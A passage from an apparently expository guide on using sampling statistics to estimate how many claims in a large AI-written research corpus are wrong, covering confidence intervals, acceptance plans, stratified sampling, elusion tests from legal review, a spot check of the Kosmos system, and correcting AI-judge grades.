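If many auditors each drew their own sample and calculated this interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table shows the results for samples in which 5 percent of claims are wrong, assuming each claim takes ten minutes to check.

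| Claims checked | Wrong | 95% interval | Wrong claims in the corpus | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2–11.2% | 43,000–224,000 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8–6.5% | 76,000–131,000 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6–5.4% | 92,000–109,000 | 1,667 |

Checking ten times as many items makes the interval only about three times narrower. For 50 errors in 1,000, the "exact" interval is 3.7 to 6.5 percent. This interval uses the binomial distribution directly and is slightly more cautious.

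### What a clean sample allows

If the auditor checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the standard error calculated from that sample is zero, even though the corpus may still contain errors. A better approach is to estimate how high the error rate could be without making such a clean sample very unlikely.

At an error rate of *p*, the chance that *n* claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. For 300 claims, it puts the error rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, which still allows 20,000 wrong claims in the corpus. (The limit is 1.2 percent if the auditor uses the exact interval, which divides the 5 percent risk between its two ends.)

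Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent, or 2,000 wrong claims, would require checking 3,000 claims and finding no errors, which would take about 500 hours. One error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5 percent in a company procedure, such as approving payments. If a sample of 60 items contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The rule of three gives a limit of 5 percent for 60 items. With two failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high, because under the binomial distribution a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures 42 percent of the time if the true rate were 5 percent.

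These limits account only for chance in which claims are sampled. The PCAOB distinguishes this "sampling risk" from the risk that an auditor examines an error and fails to recognise it, which would remain even if the auditor examined every item. If a checker catches only 70 percent of errors, the upper limit on the true error rate after finding none in 300 claims rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent, so the corpus could contain more than 28,000 wrong claims.

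### Several claims from one report

Errors within a report often have a common cause. If the agent relied on a bad source or misunderstood the question, many of the report's claims will be wrong, and checking the twentieth adds little to what the first few showed. Checking many claims from each report does save work, because the checker has to understand a report's subject and find its sources before judging any of its claims.

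The design effect measures this loss. If the auditor takes *m* claims from each report, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on claims in the same report. The correlation is 0 if errors fall independently, and 1 if each report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.2, 300 claims are worth:

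| Reports | Claims from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 60 | 5 | 1.8 | 167 |
| 15 | 20 | 4.8 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 20.8 | 14 |

If the auditor took 20 claims from each of 15 reports and found no errors, the rule of three would therefore give an upper limit of about 4.8 percent, or 96,000 wrong claims. If the auditor found 50 errors in 1,000 claims, again taking 20 from each report, the 95 percent interval would widen from 3.8–6.5 percent to 2.8–8.9 percent.

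Checking a few claims from each report can be a better use of time than checking only one, however. Suppose a checker needs 20 minutes to become familiar with a report and then ten minutes for each claim. In 55 hours, the checker could check 20 claims from each of 15 reports, which would be as informative as 63 independent claims. In the same time, one claim from each of 110 reports would provide 110 independent claims, and three claims from each of 66 reports would be as informative as 141.

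The best number depends on the correlation, which varies with the kind of error. The correlation would be low for errors spread as thinly as the invented references on arXiv, and higher for errors as concentrated as the fabrications in İlter's surveys. An auditor can estimate it from a pilot sample if the pilot contains enough errors. A sample with no errors gives no information about the correlation, so the auditor has to assume a value and state it.

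### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A client who only has to accept or reject a batch can use a plan with a fixed sample size and a maximum number of errors. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out such plans for the Bell telephone system. In their example, a buyer of parts in lots of 1,000 wants at most a 10 percent chance of accepting a lot that is 5 percent defective. The inspector tests 130 parts, accepts the lot if three or fewer are defective, and otherwise tests the rest.

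For the hypothetical corpus, consider a plan to check 300 independent claims and accept if three or fewer are wrong. The chance of passing depends on the true error rate:

| True error rate | Wrong claims in the corpus | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 93% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 65% |
| 2% | 40,000 | 15% |
| 3% | 60,000 | 2% |

Suppose the client would accept an error rate of 1 percent but not 3 percent. The chance of accepting a corpus with 3 percent errors, which Dodge and Romig call the consumer's risk, is only 2 percent, but the chance of rejecting one with 1 percent errors, the producer's risk, is 35 percent. Raising the limit to six errors would cut the producer's risk to 3 percent but raise the consumer's risk to 20 percent. Reducing the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk requires a larger sample. With 600 claims and a limit of nine errors, the producer's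 risk is 8 percent and the consumer's risk is 1.4 percent.

Accepting only samples with no errors mostly penalises good work. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares several plans that all give a lot with 3 percent defects a 10 percent chance of passing. Testing 75 parts and allowing no defects fails 29 percent of lots from a good producer whose usual defect rate is 0.45 percent. Testing 170 parts and allowing two defects fails only 4 percent of that producer's lots.

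Their tables assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If someone checking text catches only 70 percent of the errors, a corpus with a 3 percent error rate appears to have a rate of 2.1 percent, and its chance of passing the 300-claim plan rises from 2 to 12 percent.

Financial auditors recognise the same two risks and worry more about accepting bad accounts. The PCAOB reasons that an auditor who wrongly rejects a balance will ordinarily do more work and find the mistake, but one who wrongly accepts it has no reason to look further.

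*ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the audit sampling standard of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, requires auditors to count an item as an error if they can't test it by the planned method or a suitable alternative. Suppose the sample of 300 contains two wrong claims and five whose only source is missing. Under that rule the sample has seven errors and the corpus fails, but it would pass if the auditor dropped the five. An estimate of the error rate is more informative if it includes both extremes. In this example, the rate is 0.7 percent if none of the five is wrong and 2.3 percent if all of them are.

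The FRC also allows an auditor to treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. If several errors have something in common, the auditor may decide to find and test every item that shares it. For example, if two sampled claims contain misread dates from the same database, the auditor could search the corpus for every claim that cites that database. These extra checks help correct the text but don't belong in the estimate of the error rate.

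A batch should also come from one process. Dodge and Romig advise against combining parts that were made under different conditions and may differ in quality. If one model wrote half the corpus and a weaker model wrote the other half, a single verdict could accept a bad half because the good half lowers the overall error rate. Separate verdicts take much more checking, though, because a smaller batch needs almost as large a sample. Checking 300 claims takes 50 hours, so applying the same plan to each of 100 batches of 100 reports would take 5,000 hours.

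The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two relevant standards. ISO 2859-1, in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. It applies to records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. Inspection becomes stricter if quality falls and lighter if it stays good, and the threat of rejection gives the producer a reason to keep quality up. A client who receives new reports from the same agent every month could use it, but a change of model may amount to a new process, and the record of good batches would then no longer count. ISO 2859-2, in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is for a single batch or a short series, where there is no long record to rely on, so it is a better fit for a corpus delivered once.

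### Stopping early and trying again

The 2 percent risk in the 300-claim plan applies to one sample and one decision. If the corpus has a 3 percent error rate and its owner draws a new sample after each failure, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, in ten tries and more than 60 percent in 50. The owner could then show the client a genuine random sample of 300 claims with three errors or fewer.

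An owner with an AI agent can also regenerate the whole corpus and have each new version tested. If the error rate stays at 3 percent, the chances are the same, although each version is technically a new batch. The client should therefore ask how many versions failed and what the owner changed between them. Where the text has not changed, the auditor should pool all the samples. Ten samples of 300 from this corpus would together contain about 90 errors, leaving little doubt about its quality. The PCAOB's argument that wrongful rejections correct themselves also depends on pooling, because extra checking helps only if it adds to the earlier results instead of replacing them.

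Stopping early has a similar effect. An auditor might accept the corpus after 100 claims if there are no errors, after 200 if there is at most one, and otherwise after 300 if there are at most three. A corpus with 3 percent errors then has a 6.5 percent chance of passing instead of 2 percent, even though the two early limits allow a lower error rate than the last one. This is mainly because 100 claims will contain no errors about one time in 20. Stopping to reject the corpus at the fourth error is still harmless.

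The same problem affects anyone who recalculates a confidence interval as results come in. An ordinary 95 percent interval has about a 5 percent chance of missing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates it after checking each claim gives it many more chances to miss, and may stop when it does. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) therefore rules out drawing conclusions from an ordinary interval when the data determined the stopping point.

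If the auditor plans only a few looks, wider intervals are enough. With three looks, the chance that any of the 98.3 percent intervals misses the true rate is at most 5 percent, and each interval is about 22 percent wider than a 95 percent interval.

A confidence sequence lets an auditor check the interim results as often as they like. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this guarantee holds under any stopping rule. The auditor can therefore stop because the result is already clear or the money has run out, or continue past the planned end.

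*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method for finite collections such as a corpus. The auditor begins with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible error rates, and updates it after checking each claim to get a posterior. For each possible rate, the auditor divides the prior probability by the posterior probability. At the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and has an average of 1 at every later step. Since the ratio can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor therefore discards the rates whose ratio is 20 or more, and the remaining rates form the interval.

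With a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely, 50 errors in 1,000 claims give an interval of 2.8 to 8.0 percent, compared with 3.8 to 6.5 percent for the ordinary interval. The first is a little less than twice as wide, in line with the increase in width that Howard and colleagues report for their own sequences. The difference is greater when the sample contains no errors. After 300 claims without an error, the upper limit is 2.9 percent instead of about 1 percent.

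The choice of method also matters when errors are rare. Howard and colleagues give a simple formula that allows for the largest possible variation in the data. For 1,000 claims, the margin is 6.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful when the error rate is near 5 percent. They also give a version that adjusts to the variation in the sample, which suits rare errors much better.

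Election auditors already use the methods of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, and *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the approach to company accounts. But a confidence sequence does not help with retries if the auditor throws away the failed samples and starts again.

### A spot check of Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system from Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes scientific reports. An average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements in its reports to be accurate.

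That figure comes from 102 statements in three reports. Mitchener and colleagues give percentages for each type of statement but not the counts. The counts below fit those percentages, and the intervals treat the statements as independent.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36–77% |
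| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71–86% |

Synthesis statements interpret the results, so they include many of the conclusions a reader would take away. They were accurate less often than the other two types combined, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the verdicts are independent. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of statement types. If half the statements had been synthesis and the rest split evenly between the other two types, the same rates would have given an overall accuracy of 71 percent.

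The range of 71 to 86 percent is too narrow because the statements came from only three reports, an average of 34 from each. If the correlation between statements from the same report were 0.2, the 102 statements would give only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the range would be 53 to 93 percent. Nobody has published the actual correlation.

The choice of reports is a more serious problem. The instructions to the evaluators describe the statements as a random sample, but Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports "representative" and don't say they chose them at random. If they picked the reports by judgment, no formula can extend the result to other Kosmos reports. The check is still evidence that these three reports contained many errors. A typical Kosmos discovery narrative makes 25 claims, and at this accuracy about five of them would be wrong.

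The grading rules also affect what the 79.4 percent means. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They redid each data analysis or searched the literature themselves, so they tested whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them. An analysis could pass without matching every number. For synthesis, the scientists judged only whether the statement followed reasonably from the report, and assumed that the context they received was correct. When a scientist answered "unsure", the team reviewed the answer, clarified the statement if it was badly worded or incomplete, and asked for a final verdict. That makes sense for measuring the quality of the underlying ideas, but someone reading the original report would not have had the clarification.

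In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing each one with what randomly chosen genes would produce. They judged one hypothesis false, one uncertain and one well supported in part. The test is useful for the kinds of weakness it found, but it is almost no help in estimating how often Kosmos is right. Even if the three hypotheses had been a random sample, one success in three would give a 95 percent interval of 6 to 79 percent.

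Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps to control damaged cells. The data showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, and 76 percent of random gene sets showed one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat count this hypothesis as refuted, but data from only four cell lines could hardly confirm or refute it.

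The uncertain result concerned a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. Among 248 patients, the set predicted recurrence with a p-value of 0.007, and it ranked patients by risk better than about 98 percent of random 12-gene sets. But 37 percent of the random sets had at least as large an effect on risk. A checker who only reran the original analysis would have missed this and probably marked the claim as supported.

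The best result concerned CDO1, a gene whose activity before radiation predicted part of the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes (0.39 percent) had as strong a correlation. A second gene in the same hypothesis, OGT, did no better than a typical random gene. But if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes in this dataset, it would likely have found a strong correlation even if none of the genes mattered, just as a bad corpus eventually passes if its owner keeps drawing samples. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on the same data Kosmos had used. New cell lines would provide a much stronger test of CDO1.

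## Sampling more heavily where errors are likely or costly

In a simple random sample, most checks go to claims that are correct or matter little. An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling suspicious or important claims more often. The result is still valid if every claim has a known chance of selection.

### Why hand-picked claims give no error rate

Suppose an automated screen flags 5 percent of the claims in the hypothetical corpus, for instance because a number in the claim doesn't appear on the cited page. The flagged claims are wrong far more often than the rest:

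| Part of the corpus | Claims | Error rate | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,900,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 1.475% | 29,500 |

An auditor who checks only flagged claims will find about 20 percent of them wrong. Applying that rate to the whole corpus gives 400,000 wrong claims, nearly 14 times the true number. Assuming instead that all the unflagged claims are correct gives 20,000, which leaves out a third of the errors. The auditor can't estimate the error rate among the other 1.9 million claims from the flagged ones alone.

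Picking suspicious claims by eye is even worse, because nobody knows how much more likely one claim was to be picked than another. The FRC therefore lists "selecting specific items" separately from audit sampling. Similarly, *DeepFact* chose the claims in its test set for their importance and risk, so its figure of 27 percent unsupported claims is not an error rate for whole reports.

The remedy is to divide the corpus into parts, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. If *W* is a stratum's share of the corpus and *p* is the error rate in its sample, the estimate for the corpus is the sum of *Wp* over all strata. Here that is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or 1.475 percent. The estimate is sound even if the screen is inaccurate. A useless screen would produce two strata with the same error rate.

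### How many checks each stratum should get

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the checks as it has of the claims. Neyman allocation divides the checks in proportion to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *W* is the stratum's share of the claims and *p* is its error rate. This makes the standard error of the whole estimate as small as possible for a given total number of checks. The square root measures how much the verdicts vary within the stratum, and it is largest when half the claims are wrong. If *n* is the number of checks in a stratum, the standard error is the square root of the sum of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over all strata.

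For 1,000 checks, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Flagged claims checked | Unflagged claims checked | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error (wrong claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 950 | 0.38 | 7,600 |
| Proportional | 50 | 950 | 0.36 | 7,100 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.31 | 6,300 |
| Neyman | 230 | 770 | 0.28 | 5,500 |

A simple random sample would need about 1,920 checks to match the Neyman plan. Most of the Neyman plan's checks still go to claims that nobody suspects, because there are 1.9 million of them and even a small mistake in estimating their error rate would greatly change the estimated number of wrong claims.

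The auditor can also calculate the estimate by weighting each checked claim by the inverse of its selection probability. Under the Neyman plan, a flagged claim has a 230 in 100,000 chance of selection, so each one checked represents about 435 claims. Each unflagged claim checked represents about 2,468. If the auditor finds 46 wrong claims among the flagged and 4 among the unflagged, the estimated total is 46 × 435 + 4 × 2,468, or about 29,900 wrong claims, an error rate of 1.5 percent. Without the weights, the auditor would report 50 wrong in 1,000, or 5 percent.

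This method works even if every claim has a different probability of being selected, as long as none is zero. An older text of the PCAOB standard likewise requires that all items "have an opportunity to be selected". In practice, very small probabilities are a problem because a single error with a very large weight can dominate the total.

### Using a model's stated confidence

A language model can state how confident it is in each answer, which gives auditors an easy way to form strata. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model gave its answer and a probability from 1 to 100 that the answer was correct.

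On questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's mean confidence was 10 points above its accuracy, and the worst model's was nearly 60 points above. But answers given with higher confidence were generally more accurate, which is enough for stratification. Auditing mostly low-confidence answers would still bias the estimated error rate unless the results were weighted, because the sample would underrepresent the errors that a model makes confidently.

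Choi and colleagues then simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5 percent of the questions in a text-only test correctly. Each audit checked 200 answers, and the table shows how far the estimates typically fell from the true accuracy:

| Allocation across confidence levels | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 |
| Proportional | 2.46 |
| Neyman, using the true rates | 2.41 |

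By the usual formula, an estimate from a simple random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation was therefore only modestly better than a simple random sample, and equal allocation was much worse. GPT-5.5 had given most of its answers with high confidence, and equal allocation used too many checks on the few others. In the hypothetical corpus, equal allocation does better than proportional because the small flagged stratum contains two thirds of the errors. An auditor who knows nothing about the strata is safer with proportional allocation, which cannot do much worse than a simple random sample.

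Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. Choi and colleagues approximate the allocation with a pilot of ten checks per stratum. They add half an error to each stratum's pilot error count and divide by 11, so that a stratum with no errors in its pilot doesn't get an estimated rate of zero.

In the hypothetical corpus, the pilot would typically find two wrong claims among the flagged claims and none among the rest, giving estimated error rates of 23 and 4.5 percent. The second estimate is nine times the true rate, but the resulting plan to sample about 100 flagged and 900 unflagged claims still has a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points, close to the lowest possible.

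Pooling the pilot results with the later checks can bias the estimate. If a pilot happens to find too few errors, its stratum may get fewer further checks, and the misleading pilot then counts for more in the average. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by letting the pilot items represent only themselves and using the later sample to estimate errors in the rest of the stratum.

Their tests differ from an audit of research reports because multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, and writing agents don't usually state their confidence in each claim. But an auditor can form strata from any other score that tends to be higher for wrong claims, such as the number of failed link tests in a report.

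### Testing the part that nobody suspected

Lawyers have a standard way to estimate what a screen has missed, called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the relevant documents from a collection that may run to millions, and often uses keywords or software to find them. The test takes a random sample of the documents that the search rejected. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate, and multiplying it by the number of rejected documents estimates how many relevant ones the search missed.

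In the hypothetical corpus, the elusion rate is only 0.5 percent (9,500 errors in 1.9 million claims), yet the screen has missed 32 percent of all the errors. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers against reading an elusion rate of 3 percent as proof that a search found 97 percent of the relevant documents. In their example, a search with an elusion rate of 5 percent has found only 55 percent of the relevant documents.

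The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only four wrong claims among 770. The 95 percent interval is about 0.2 to 1.3 percent, or 3,800 to 25,000 wrong claims. If the flagged part contains 20,000 errors, the screen could have missed anywhere from a sixth of all errors to more than half.

Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar example in which reviewers find ten relevant documents in an elusion sample of 1,500. The search appears to have found 67 percent of the relevant documents, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total number of relevant documents as known, although it was estimated from another sample.

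An elusion test samples only unflagged claims, so it cannot detect errors that the screen flagged and a person then cleared. Suppose reviewers check all 100,000 flagged claims but recognise only 16,000 of the 20,000 wrong ones. The test still gives an estimate of 9,500 remaining errors, but the 4,000 that reviewers missed bring the true total to 13,500.

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the elusion test with an independent, blind review in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company. The blind review covered documents from every part of the collection, including those the barristers had already judged. The elusion test's estimate of the share of relevant documents found was 16 to 36 percentage points too high on five of six topics and 14 points too low on the sixth.

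Some of the gap arose because the barristers who had done the original review also judged the elusion samples. Reviewers in that position often know that the sample is not supposed to contain anything relevant. On one topic, the estimated share of relevant documents that the search had found was 91 percent using the barristers' verdicts, but 40 percent using an independent reviewer's verdicts on the same sample. Two members of the team had developed a rival to the search tool under test, but the weakness they describe would affect any tool.

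ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a more extreme result from a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the search appeared to have found every relevant document. A blind expert review of a random sample from the whole collection estimated that it had found 64 percent. Both results could be right, because human reviewers had seen the missing documents and marked them as irrelevant.

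According to ACEDS, courts in two large US cases refused to accept an elusion sample alone and also ordered samples from the reviewed documents. An auditor of a text corpus should likewise sample cleared claims, and mix all the samples together so that the checkers can't tell which claims the screen flagged.

### Weighting claims by readers or harm

So far every wrong claim has counted equally. Accountants care more about how much money is misstated than about how many entries are wrong, so they often use monetary-unit sampling. The auditor draws dollars at random from the accounts and checks the transaction each dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one.

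The average misstated fraction over the sampled dollars estimates the share of the total value that is misstated. If one of 200 sampled dollars belongs to an entirely false invoice, another belongs to an invoice with half its recorded value misstated, and the rest belong to correct invoices, the estimate is 1.5/200, or 0.75 percent. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* recommends the method for accounts with few misstatements and no zero-value items. An item recorded at zero contains no dollars, so it cannot be drawn.

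Election auditors use a related method. They can draw batches of ballots with probability proportional to the largest error each batch could contain, as *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains.

In a text corpus, the number of readers can replace the dollar value. Suppose 20,000 of the 2 million claims appear in popular reports and account for half of all reading. If 5 percent of these are wrong and 29,500 claims are wrong overall, then about 1.4 percent of the others are wrong. Each time someone reads a claim, the chance that it is wrong is therefore about 3.2 percent, more than twice the 1.475 percent error rate across all claims. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about ten of the popular ones, but a sample of the same size drawn in proportion to readership would include about 500. The share of wrong claims in that sample directly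 estimates the 3.2 percent. Weighting each checked claim by the inverse of its readership also gives an estimate of the 1.475 percent, though a less precise one than a simple random sample would give.

Weighting by possible harm works the same way. An auditor might give a date in a guidebook a weight of 1 and a drug dose a weight of 100. The result is the share of the total weight that belongs to wrong claims. This share depends on the judgment that a wrong dose is 100 times as bad as a wrong date, so the auditor should set and publish the weights before checking any claims. Every claim needs a weight above zero, or parts of the corpus will have no chance of selection.

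An AI screen can make this kind of sampling more efficient. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, the auditor has a prediction of what fraction of each transaction's value is misstated. Ideally, the auditor would draw transactions in proportion to their true misstatement in dollars. A transaction with twice the error would then be drawn twice as often and weighted half as much, so every check would give the same, correct estimate of the total misstatement. The true misstatements aren't known in advance, so the auditor can instead use each transaction's value multiplied by its predicted misstated fraction.

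Using the predictions to choose the sample is risky if they may be badly wrong. A false transaction that the AI system rates as almost certainly correct has a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight if it is drawn. When the quality of the predictions is unknown, the method therefore draws by value alone and uses the predictions only to adjust the estimate. If the sampled transactions have higher predicted errors than the draw would produce on average, and the predictions have been tracking the real errors, the method lowers the estimate. The method bases the size of this adjustment on earlier checks, and the adjustment shrinks towards zero if the predictions are useless.

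The resulting interval is valid whether the predictions are good or bad, and the auditor can stop at any time. In simulations, accurate predictions substantially reduced the number of checks needed, while poor ones made little difference. Some of these simulations used only 200 transactions, so the reduction could be quite different for a corpus of 2 million claims.

### Errors too rare to sample

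Suppose ten claims in the corpus contain errors that could kill someone, such as a drug dose ten times too high. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims has a 0.5 percent chance of including at least one of them. Checking 10,000 claims would take about 1,700 hours and raise the chance to only 5 percent. A 95 percent chance would require checking about 518,000 claims, which would take one person 43 years of full-time work and would probably still miss most of the ten.

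Stratification helps only if something distinguishes these claims from the rest. For example, a program could list every claim that contains a drug dose. If that list had 4,000 claims and included eight of the ten dangerous errors, one person could check all of it in about 670 hours.

A patent lawsuit shows how much a targeted search can add to a random sample. According to the court order in FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, one company had 590,706 documents that its searches had not retrieved or its reviewers had rejected. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant documents. A new search for documents about neck fans that mentioned either of two people then returned 28 documents from the same set, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

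The court's special master took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But finding two relevant documents in a random sample of 2,397 already implied that roughly 490 remained in the pile, and a sample of that size had an 89 percent chance of missing all 28. The test had reasonably estimated how many relevant documents were left, and finding them required a different kind of search. The special master still rightly concluded that when relevant documents are rare and the pile is large, the parties may need further searches despite a low elusion rate.

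A list of drug doses misses some dangerous errors, and an elusion test is too weak to reveal them. In the example, two dangerous errors remain among the 1,996,000 claims not on the list. If reviewers checked 3,000 of those claims and found no dangerous errors, there could still be up to about 2,000 by the rule of three.

Planting wrong doses, some in tables and some written out in words, tests the list better, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The program would not list a false statement that a poisonous mushroom is edible, because the statement contains no dose.

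## Grading everything with an AI judge and correcting for its errors

If an AI judge grades all 2 million claims in the hypothetical corpus, it will reject some correct claims and accept some wrong ones, so the share it accepts is not the share that are correct. An auditor can correct for this with a calibration set, a group of claims that both people and the judge have graded. But the judge saves less human checking than one might expect, and the best-known correction can give a less precise estimate than the human grades alone.

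### From pass rate to error rate

Let *θ* be the share of claims that are correct. The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of correct claims it accepts, and its false-positive rate, *α*, is the share of wrong claims it accepts. Its pass rate is therefore

*q* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* − *α*)/(*s* − *α*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction estimates the share of wrong claims, 1 − *θ*, as (*s* − *q*)/(*s* − *α*).

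Suppose the judge accepts 98 percent of correct claims and passes 95 percent of the corpus. The error rate then depends on how many wrong claims it lets through:

| Wrong claims the judge accepts | Error rate | Wrong claims in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4% | 88,000 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 125,000 |

In the first case, about 62,000 of the 100,000 rejected claims are wrong and 38,000 are correct. The judge also accepted about 26,000 wrong claims.

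The estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity, *s*, because nearly all the claims are correct. With a false-positive rate of 30 percent, lowering *s* from 98 to 97 percent cuts the estimate from 4.4 to 3.0 percent. At 95 percent the estimate is zero, and below that it is negative.

Without the correction, the share of claims the judge rejects overstates the error rate when few claims are wrong and understates it when many are. For example, a judge that accepts 98 percent of correct claims and 30 percent of wrong ones would reject 2.7 percent of the claims in a corpus where 1 percent are wrong, and 15.6 percent where 20 percent are wrong.

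A judge, like the people who saw AI explanations, can be accurate overall and still miss most errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for one that accepted every comment. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

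The judges also failed to return a usable verdict in 9.7 percent of cases. An auditor can count a missing verdict as a rejection if they apply the same rule to the calibration set.

### Why grading more claims doesn't help

The auditor has to estimate *s* and *α* from the calibration set, which adds uncertainty. If that set contains *n*₁ correct and *n*₀ wrong claims, and the judge grades *M* others, Choi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

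[*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *θ*)²*α*(1 − *α*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *α*)²

Only the first term depends on how many claims the judge grades, and at 2 million it is practically zero. The other two shrink only if people label more claims. Dividing by (*s* − *α*)² magnifies all three terms when the judge can barely tell correct claims from wrong ones.

When errors are rare, a random calibration set contains few wrong claims. If 4.4 percent of claims are wrong, a set of 200 has about nine. If the judge accepts three of the nine, the 95 percent interval for its false-positive rate runs from 12 to 65 percent. Even if the auditor knew the sensitivity exactly, that range would allow an error rate anywhere from 3.5 to 9.1 percent. The judge might also reject all nine, which would make its estimated false-positive rate zero. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval guards against this by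 adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each group.

A random calibration set of 1,000 claims would contain about 44 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 98 percent of correct claims and 30 percent of wrong ones, the corrected error rate has a standard error of 0.78 percentage points. Counting the wrong claims among the same 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.65 points. The correction is less precise because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge, and not to estimate the corpus's error rate directly.

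A calibration set with a larger share of wrong claims helps a little. The best mix for this judge is about 870 correct and 130 wrong claims, which lowers the standard error to 0.72 points. But finding 130 wrong claims would require checking about 3,000 claims at random, and directly counting the errors in those 3,000 would give a standard error of only 0.38 points.

The auditor can't save time by measuring the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong claims it accepts) on wrong claims it has already rejected, because that rate would always be zero. The auditor can also plant errors, but if they are easier to catch than natural ones, the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

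### Prediction-powered inference

A different method also uses the human labels as direct evidence about the corpus. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine a small set of reliable measurements with many machine predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, however poor the predictions are.

The auditor first averages the judge's scores over the whole corpus, counting 1 for an accepted claim and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose the average is 0.95. People then label a random sample of 200 claims. They find 188 correct, while the judge accepts 192:

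| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 185 | 3 | 188 |
| Wrong | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

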